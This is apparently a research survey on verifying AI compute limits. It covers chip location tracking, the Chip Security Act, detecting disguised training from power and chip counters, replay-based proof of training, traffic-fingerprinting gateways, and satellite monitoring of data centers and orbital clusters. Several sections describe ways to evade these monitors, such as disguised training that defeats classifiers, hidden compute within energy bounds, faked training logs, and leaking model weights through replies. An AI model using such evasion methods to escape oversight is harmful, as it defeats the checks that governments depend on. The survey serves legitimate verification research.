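Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers use it to monitor the performance of their chips across several data centers, and it can also indicate which country a chip is in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that "neoclouds" (newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool, which is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement.

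Fleet Intelligence combines server data with measurements of signal delay to judge whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Although Nvidia designed the chips and wrote the software, it will also send people to check sites in person, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

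The United States is also close to a legal requirement. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, first described to Reuters a bill that would have required tracking of exported chips and kept unlicensed chips from starting up. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025. It would require companies to add location-verification technology to AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

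An early draft barred any feature that could disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The draft also postponed stronger measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. It defines a "chip security mechanism" as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The Commerce Department would choose among these options and have a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that periodic audits at the customer's site would be enough. Rehman objects that owners can prepare for such audits, and that inspections work only if they are random or made at very short notice. The criticism is sound, since an owner who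 knew the date could return missing chips in time for the count.

Companies and lawmakers have argued over whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Nvidia has since decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that country-level location checks are infeasible.

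On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act had not become law as of December 4, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

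The March text has a much narrower purpose than a treaty would. It covers chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not apply to a cluster on an American military base. It also addresses only whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, so a company could comply fully while using the chips for a training run of any size.

### Old chips, foreign switches and tampering

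Millions of chips without these functions are already in use, and an agreement that relied on new chips would miss the existing ones for years. Koopmanschap and Barten say that devices outside the chip might cover chips that lack built-in security, but they consider it an open question whether this would work in every case. The retrofitted guarantee processor is one such device, though at a closed site the owner would be the one to fit it.

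Better engineering cannot remove the political objection to remote control, which is that whoever signs the licenses can shut down another country's computers. The companies that would build in the keys are mostly American or depend on American technology. China has already objected to the mere suspicion of such controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways in) in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking functions and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown were mature technologies. It did not cite tests of the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or off-switches and argued that building them in would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

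No public evidence supports the claim about the H20. But a chip that reports its location to foreign servers needs a secret key and software that communicates with them, and the buyer cannot easily confirm that the software does nothing else. To ease such doubts, Petrie and colleagues recommend open designs for the guarantee processor, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which anyone can examine.

They would also share control of the licenses, so that a license would be valid only if all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments approved it. Any one government can stop everyone's training if approval must be unanimous, and a government in the minority can still lose the use of its own chips if a majority is enough. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing control this way and lists several unsettled questions, including who would hold the keys and what would happen if a government failed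 to answer.

Ansari would match the protection against tampering to the attacker. Companies avoiding fees or paperwork would mostly look for software flaws, which good versions of existing protections can handle. Well-funded groups might attack some chips physically, so the protection should make cheating cost more than complying. Ansari falls back on tamper evidence only against governments.

According to Ansari, that evidence might come to light through inspections, cutting open sample chips, or inconsistencies in the chip registry. A verifier who can't reach the hardware could use only the registry. A FlexHEG enclosure would add another clue, because a chip that had wiped its keys after an intrusion could no longer sign reports. However, a breakdown would have the same effect.

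## Experiments in recognizing training from outside the chip

A verifier who does not trust a chip's own reports can look for traces of its computation elsewhere, such as in the current the chip draws or the data that leaves the building. Researchers have tested several such methods, most in 2026. Some recognize training very reliably on a single chip, but nearly all need equipment at the site.

### Classifiers and disguised work

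Unlike inference, training works backward through the model to calculate the gradient and then updates the model's weights. These steps create differences in power draw, data traffic and chip activity that a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, can use to tell training from inference.

Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a university's computing cluster, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The classifiers used the cluster's power draw and network traffic, and each machine's processor and memory activity.

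The people who used that cluster had no reason to disguise their work. A classifier learns which features usually accompany training, and someone trying to evade it can change some of those features while still training a model. The 95% figure therefore shows how different ordinary jobs look from one another, but not how many disguised jobs the classifier would catch. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested classifiers on disguised jobs.

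Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a classifier could recognize training from a chip's built-in counters. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 different jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, about 117 chip-hours, and read nine counters once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them, which produced 20 families of disguise. To simulate an operator using a new kind of disguise, they tested each family on a classifier trained without it. Average accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 43% for the hardest disguise.

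The counters are on the chip, so this method still relies on readings from the chip itself. Rahman and Tajdari assume that additional hardware would stop the owner from altering the readings or sending false ones.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings a second. The traces covered training and inference with 17 open language models, as well as 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power draw during the update at the end of each step, probably because the chip is waiting for its memory.

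Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training in four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training in three of the disguises when each was new to it, but only 48% to 88% in the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power raised the lowest figure to 98%. They wrote that rule to catch this particular disguise, so the improvement is weaker evidence of how well the method would detect training in a new one.

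A classifier of this kind depends on examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had described, in which a detector learns what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 running a small language model. The detector learned only from recordings of inference and idling. On the test day it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if every chip in a 10,000-chip cluster produced false alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 1,000 an hour.

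The weak point is the reference recording, which inspectors would have to make on the operator's own chips while ensuring that the operator was not training. If the recording contains training, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would also need more than one session, because in one check a monitor using a reference from a single day raised alarms on 29% of the same work on other days.

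The reference must also cover every kind of work the operator declares, because an alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept Kimpson's monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The method therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare all work on their chips, but not one that restricts only training.

### Power use at a known site

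One meter could measure a whole building, which would take much less equipment than putting a probe on every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s draw, does not identify a building as an AI facility. But at a known site, a verifier can study how the load fluctuates. In large-scale training, all the chips pause together to exchange gradients, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference usually has no steady rhythm because it serves many users at different moments.

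Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated readings to test whether a meter could reveal this rhythm, which drifts as chips heat up or slow down. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the typical level for that frame.
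3. Find the path from frame to frame that follows the strongest fluctuations, with a penalty whenever it changes frequency.
4. Calculate a score for the path and report training if the score is above a threshold.

score = (total strength along the path − total penalty) ÷ number of frames

In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, the method caught at least 96% of training when the operator did not try to hide it. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, so electricity bills would be useless for detecting training.

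A 1% rate still means about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the readings over a whole day, which reduced false alarms to roughly one day in a thousand. They tried eight kinds of disguise, and only one hid much. Its strongest version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87% of the runs that used it. In a real training test with a small model, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%.

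These detection rates come from a model of a data center, and the researchers built the inference part of that model themselves. Some permitted work, such as inference in large batches, may have a rhythm similar to that of training. Equipment that smooths a data center's power draw could hide the rhythm, and operators may install it anyway to protect the grid. Finding a rhythm also does not reveal the size of the training run, which is what matters for a compute limit.

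In a companion study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers asked how much hidden computation a meter could rule out. They started from a simple relation:

energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, work in a 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. A verifier who sees only total energy use has to allow for the higher figure. If the declared work needs less, the operator can use the difference for hidden work, which can take as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

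If the declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, the difference allows hidden operations equal to (2.19 − 1.10) × 0.42 ÷ 0.51 = 0.90 of capacity. Uncertainty about the overhead adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed 1 because the hidden work uses an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast.

This is an upper bound, and it counts operations on zeros, which do no useful work. In tests on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues hid operations equal to 0.41 of capacity without using more energy than honest work could use. The bound falls to 0.059 if the verifier can rerun the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and can rule out some idle states and the kinds of hidden work that use the least energy. But no method for observing the clock speed is ready to deploy, and rerunning the work barely lowers the bound if the clock speed is unknown.

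At top speed, the 10,000 chips in the earlier examples could perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 29 days. If the A100 results applied to them, an operator could hide about 10^25 operations from someone with a power meter and knowledge of the number format. The operator could still hide about 1.5 × 10^24 from someone with all the extra information. Total energy use is therefore a poor check on the lower proposed limits.

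### Repeating part of a run

If an agreement permits training below a limit, the verifier also needs evidence about what a declared run involved. Replay, the method behind proof of training, supplies it by rerunning stretches of the run from saved snapshots. Jia and colleagues introduced the idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), with the aim of making a check cheaper than the training itself. Besides the snapshots and the data, the developer's log holds the training settings and fingerprints of the data. A rerun rarely matches the next snapshot exactly, because chips can round numbers differently, so the test allows a small error. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a paper on data privacy, expresses the condition as an inequality:

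distance between the logged result and the repeated result ≤ tolerance

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the developer saves a snapshot every 100 steps, making ten segments. The verifier chooses steps 301 to 400. For simplicity, the model is one number and the tolerance is 0.001. If the log gives 0.5120 at step 400 and the repeat gives 0.5123, the segment passes. If the repeat gives 0.5310, the developer has to explain the difference.

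Repeating one segment takes a tenth of the compute needed to repeat the whole run. Checking three of the ten segments at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one false segment if five are false, and a 30% chance if only one is. Repeating 1% of a real run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10^23 FLOP, or 29 days on 100 of the chips in the earlier examples.

The work can be repeated without entering the original data center, but this requires taking the log out of it. The log contains the model and its training data, which developers guard closely. The work therefore has to be repeated somewhere the developer cannot alter the result and the verifier cannot copy the data, such as the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose.

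A developer might also produce a false log. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers found ways to fake proofs of learning with little computation, and making the method robust remains an open problem. Even a genuine log shows only that the declared run took place and doesn't rule out other training on the same chips.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts replay to agreements by tying the logs to particular chips. Each chip's firmware would save snapshots at random times, and the owner would have to produce a training log that accounts for every snapshot. Because remote reports are not enough when the owner holds the hardware, inspectors would also check a random sample of chips for tampering.

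The number of inspections needed depends on the limit. Shavit calculates how many would give a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end, if each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average. The calculation applies to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because snapshots from the permitted part of a run are not evidence of a violation.

| Limit on training | Inspections a year for an owner with 100,000 chips |
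|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,980 |
| 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 13,300 |

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be enough for a worldwide limit of about 10^25 FLOP and a world stock of 10 million chips, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million chips, which would require about twice as many inspectors as Shavit estimated. Nobody has built the system these calculations assume, and Shavit leaves several technical problems open.

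Owners could send the selected servers to a neutral site for inspection, so inspectors would not have to enter the data center. The people who run a military base might find this easier to accept than a visit from foreign inspectors. Owners could not do this with servers on a satellite.

### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

The exchange of gradients would be a clear sign of training, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that it stays on the cluster's internal network. Someone watching the outside connections sees only modest and irregular traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose using the outside connections in a different way, by making the operator account for everything that crosses them:

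1. A gateway sits on every data link between the cluster and the outside world.
2. The gateway overwrites technical details in which the operator could hide a message, and sends data out on a fixed schedule so that timing cannot carry one.
3. It calculates fingerprints of the contents and sends only those to the verifier. The operator stores the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints, and the operator submits the matching contents to a secure facility that repeats the work.

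Passive splitters in the optical fiber let each side check what the other's equipment sends, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. The verifier only needs to check a random sample of the records. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway, in Python. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. They expect real equipment to keep up, since others have built devices that do similar work at that speed. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

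Their other figures are estimates of how much information could still leak. The largest leak is through the AI's replies, because repeating the computation does not always reproduce them exactly. They put this leak at about 0.1 bit per word fragment. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making replies exactly repeatable could shrink this leak considerably, and some developers have already released software for that purpose.

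The study does not cover repeating the work, judging whether that work was legal, or searching for undeclared chips. It also does not cover physical monitoring of the site, although the design depends on the gateway being the only way for data to leave. Even a perfect gateway would not stop a hidden training run, but would only make it hard to get the results out. This is a serious gap at a military base that could use the model on site.

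### What inspectors would have to install

| Method | What it needs | Where | Whether someone must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using built-in counters | Protection against false readings | In every chip | Yes, unless the protection is tamper-proof |
| Current probe | A probe and a recorder | On the power cables of each chip | Yes, and probably continuous monitoring on site |
| Power meter for the whole site | A tamper-evident meter | On the main power supply | Yes, to look for signs of tampering |
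| Replay alone | The developer's log and a trusted computer | Away from the site | No |
| Replay with snapshots from the chips | Logging firmware as well | On every chip | Yes, unless the owner sends chips out for inspection |
| Traffic fingerprinting | A gateway | On every outside data link | Yes, because the site needs continuous physical monitoring |

Installing an instrument before a base closes or a satellite launches still requires access, because inspectors have to fit it and confirm that it measures the right thing. For Kimpson's method, they would also have to record the permitted work over several days. Any new kind of work would need a new recording, and nobody could be on board a satellite to supervise it. Kimpson found that the pattern for inference stayed stable over five days, which does not establish that it would stay stable for the five years a satellite might operate.

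None of these experiments used a frontier-size cluster or hardware in orbit. The MIT data come from a shared cluster with cooperative users. Rahman and Tajdari's largest tests used eight chips in one server, and each current-probe study used a single chip. A 10,000-chip cluster is 1,250 times as large as the biggest system on which anyone in these studies tried to disguise training.

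## Satellite images of data centers on the ground

Satellites can photograph a data center without its owner's permission or access to the site. The images can help show that a data center exists and roughly how many chips it could hold, but they reveal almost nothing about what those chips compute.

### What shows from above

Most of the images come from commercial satellites that record reflected sunlight, so they look like ordinary photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

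1. Cooling equipment. AI chips produce so much heat that the equipment usually extends outside, where it appears as rectangular units with fans on top.
2. Backup generators. These are rectangular units too, usually diesel-powered, and they stand in a row beside the building.
3. A substation, which brings in power from the grid. American substations are mostly in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a separate building with cables coming out.

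Analysts need pixels of 50 centimeters or smaller to identify these features, and about 30 centimeters to count the fans on a cooling unit. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with 10-meter pixels, which are enough to show cleared land and new buildings.

A series of images can follow construction from cleared ground through foundations, steel frame and roof to the installation of cooling and power equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images of the foundations, taken before the roof covers them, may show where the rows of servers will stand.

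Such a series can also test an owner's claims. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its planned 100-MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. Images showed unfinished foundations that month and some bare foundation as late as August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permission for 15. In both cases, people knew where to look and had a specific claim or limit to check, as inspectors would at a declared site.

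Thermal infrared satellites record heat instead of reflected light. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has pixels of about 3.5 meters, too coarse to count fans but probably fine enough to show warm roofs and cooling equipment. SatVu advertises in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images reveal when a data center starts running. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious and lists thermal images as a subject for future research. Heat also doesn't show whether a data center is running AI or other computing. Satellites have also detected heat from a cryptocurrency mine, as *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reported.

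### From cooling fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can do. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. Its estimate of computing power then takes three steps:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

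number of chips = IT power ÷ power needed per chip, including its share of other equipment

H100-equivalents = number of chips × speed of each chip ÷ speed of an H100

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these features. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to a capacity of about 212 MW.

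For the second step, suppose a building has 10 MW of IT power and contains only H100s. Each draws up to 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power. Epoch's method adds 14% for networking and other equipment, bringing the total to 1,454 watts per H100, so the building could run about 6,900 of them.

Most estimates are less accurate than the one for Omaha. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. At sites where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but this is not an independent test because Epoch had used the same figures to adjust the model. Overall, Epoch estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would then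 usually be between 71 and 140 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW. They caught the mistake because that was unrealistic for a building of its size, but they might have missed a smaller one. Some of Amazon's data centers have no obvious fans outside, although they can house tens of thousands of chips.

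Images also do not show which chips are inside. Unless the owner has disclosed this, Epoch infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. Epoch checks its power figures against permits and company statements. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Analysts would probably find few such documents for a closed military site and might not know whose chips were there, so their estimate would be much less certain.

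### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a good test of the method on a site in a rival country. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, using commercial satellite images, Huawei's own documents and estimates of its chip sales.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the North zone, the images show few cooling towers, and one building has no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out. The other two zones have four buildings that look complete and have dense cooling equipment. The model estimates their total IT power capacity at 286 MW.

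The next step was to decide which buildings were running. In some images the cooling fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades move while the satellite is recording. In another, water vapor seems to be rising from a cooling tower. *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in Epoch AI's catalog, gives the evidence for each building and the resulting totals.

| Building | Evidence | Running from about | Total IT power on site | Total computing power |
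|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving fans, and later water vapor | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100-equivalents |
| 4 | Moving fans and parked cars | May 2026 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 5 | Moving fans | August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 2 | A local government notice of completion, but no signs of operation yet | December 2026 (forecast) | 216 MW | 104,000 |

The forecast of 216 MW is lower than the 286 MW that the cooling equipment could support because Epoch multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the wider Horinger development area. The share in Huawei's own buildings may be higher or lower.

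No outsider has seen the chips, so Cottier and Bye estimated their number from Huawei's sales, assuming that Huawei installs chips about four months after sale. They concluded that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 79,800 H100s, and the older chips bring the total to about 81,000. Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March, so the buildings would hold about 12% of them. That share is plausible, but half or twice as many chips would be nearly as plausible.

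The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the rate in the earlier examples, Horinger would reach 10^25 FLOP in two to eight days, so the uncertainty hardly matters for a limit at that level. It matters a great deal for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which would take from seven months to more than two years to reach.

Horinger was also easy to find, because construction began after an official ceremony in 2023 and Huawei has published documents about its equipment. The study is good evidence that outsiders can estimate the size of a large, known data center in China to within about a factor of two, but much weaker evidence that they could find one nobody had mentioned.

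### Finding sites that nobody has announced

Epoch's catalog of data centers has grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figure of 15% of the world's AI chips from a 2025 version. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the catalog covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power in September 2026. By December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The increase suggests that many of the missing chips were in places Epoch had not yet studied, rather than in hidden ones. The catalog also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones.

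Epoch's analysts usually learn of a data center from a news report, company announcement or database, and then use satellite images to find its exact location. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, they searched images of Madison County and found buildings that resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without such leads, because even very large ones can look too generic.

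Cost is also an obstacle for researchers, though less so for governments. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, imaging all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost about $144 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about what images can detect. They estimate that detection is mostly reliable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, and much weaker below that. They concede that this estimate depends on a single analysis, by Joshua Clymer, who published a classifier for recognizing data centers in 2025. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

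Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If there were 10, a true detection rate as low as 74% would be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level. With 30 sites, the rate could be as low as 90%. For small sites, the four misses are consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 50%. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that range detection begins to fail.

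Koopmanschap and Barten also do not say how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centers. In a search of a million buildings, wrongly flagging 1% would give analysts 10,000 false leads to check.

Cooling is the better argument for a boundary near 10 MW. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs that much cooling but can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and very few other buildings of that size have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have them, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At lower power levels, a data center's cooling equipment looks increasingly like that of other buildings.

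| Computing power | Power draw | Typical cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a small building | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, found on 43% of US commercial buildings | 290 days |

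The power figures are rounded and depend on how efficient the chips are. At Horinger, 170 MW supports 81,000 H100-equivalents, so 10,000 would need about 21 MW. Less efficient chips need more power for the same computing capacity, so a cluster of them would be easier to see than an equivalent cluster of the latest American chips.

The table describes what an analyst could recognize when already looking at the right building, which partly explains why practitioners use higher size thresholds for finding sites. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many below 100 MW. Intelligence agencies, with better satellites and other sources, may find smaller ones. Deliberate hiding would raise the size at which detection becomes reliable, but researchers know little about how much.

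Satellite images are therefore most useful for the highest proposed limits. Reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year would take 79,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 80 MW, while reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 790 and draw less than 1 MW. Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, would also fall well below the 10-MW mark, although it is large enough to break the strictest proposed limit.

### Electricity records as a second source

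Power companies' records can help with the search because data centers use a lot of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW and, with 70% confidence, between 335 and 1,325 above 10 MW. An inspectorate could examine the sites above 10 MW one by one.

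Both figures are probably too low today. Pilz and Heim said their count of the larger sites probably missed some Chinese data centers and some that companies run for themselves, and the industry has grown rapidly since 2023. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 data centers in China alone, with a combined capacity of over 24 GW. The average is about 24 MW, so many must be above 10 MW. Everlyn and colleagues also found that published estimates of China's total capacity differed by a factor of 15.

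Other industries use power around the clock too. Koopmanschap and Barten mention metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals. They also cite 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. A cryptocurrency mine is especially hard to tell from an AI data center because it is also a building full of computers that run day and night.

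Electricity records are therefore most useful when combined with images. If a building looks ordinary but uses as much power as a small town, or has far more cooling equipment than its declared business needs, investigators have a reason to look more closely. They can also use each source to confirm the other. At Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists compared the sizes of two substations in satellite images and inferred that one could supply about 150 MW. The local power company had announced that it would provide another 150 MW through a new substation. The comparison was possible only because the company had published its figure.

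### What the chips are computing

Moving fans and water vapor show that a data center is running when the satellite passes over. They look the same whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Measuring how hard the chips are working is also difficult, because analysts can count the fans but can't tell how fast they turn. The pattern that Kimpson and colleagues used to recognize training repeats about once a second, far too fast for a few images a month to capture.

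Public knowledge of how companies use these buildings comes almost entirely from sources other than satellite images. Epoch AI defines an AI data center by its hardware, and includes sites used for experiments, training and inference. At Horinger, Huawei's documents describe servers designed for both training and inference, so even knowing the exact equipment would not show which of the two the site is used for.

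Two other sites in Inner Mongolia illustrate the difficulty. The first, at Ulanqab, belongs to the Chinese company VNET and has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists the chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. VNET has said that the site handles work related to training, but the images do not show this.

The second is a data center that the AI company DeepSeek is building. TechNode (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there and use them only for inference. Satellite images should show the construction's progress and roughly when the site starts running. If DeepSeek later trained a model there, the buildings and cooling equipment could look exactly the same.

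## Watching and inspecting satellites in orbit

Satellites are easier to find than small data centers on the ground, which look like other buildings. Satellites follow predictable paths, and several governments and companies track them, which is why Forethought describes orbital data centers as unusually easy to observe. Observers can estimate from a distance how much power a satellite has, and from that how many chips it could run. Nothing in the published cases suggests that they could also tell what the chips were computing.

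### Launch, orbit and shape

Tracking starts with the launch. In *Arms Control Verification*, a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Ben Baseley-Walker and Brian Weeden rank launches among the easiest parts of space activity to verify. A rocket gives off so much heat on its way to orbit that satellites with infrared sensors can detect it, and the United States has used such sensors since the 1960s. A state could hardly launch the 106 satellites in the earlier example without other governments noticing.

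Radars and telescopes then follow the satellite. A radar times the echo of its signal to find the satellite's distance, and the shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the satellite is approaching or receding. Measurements from several passes are enough to calculate the orbit. *Constant Vigilance* (Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill, 2023) reports that the US military tracks more than 23,000 objects larger than 10 centimeters and publishes a catalogue of them. China, Russia, France and the European Union have their own networks, as do private companies, so the parties to a treaty would not all have to trust American data. But most states cannot collect such data themselves.

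Large fleets of satellites are harder to track. UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), written for a UN group of experts, lists big constellations and very small satellites among the objects that strain existing tracking networks. It adds that states have trouble watching anything in orbit continuously. Nearly 18,000 satellites were in orbit in August 2026, according to *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026). SpaceX's license for Starmind allows more than 50 times as many.

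Images also show a satellite's shape and external condition. When the European Space Agency lost contact with its observation satellite Envisat in April 2012, a French satellite photographed it from about 100 kilometers away and a German radar imaged it. The body and solar panel looked intact. The fault was somewhere inside, so the images did not show why Envisat had stopped responding, even though the agency knew every component on board. An observer inspecting another country's orbital data center would know less about the satellite and have a harder question to answer.

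### Estimating power from panels and radiators

A satellite's solar panels limit its computing much as cooling equipment limits that of a building:

electrical power = panel area × sunlight per square meter × efficiency

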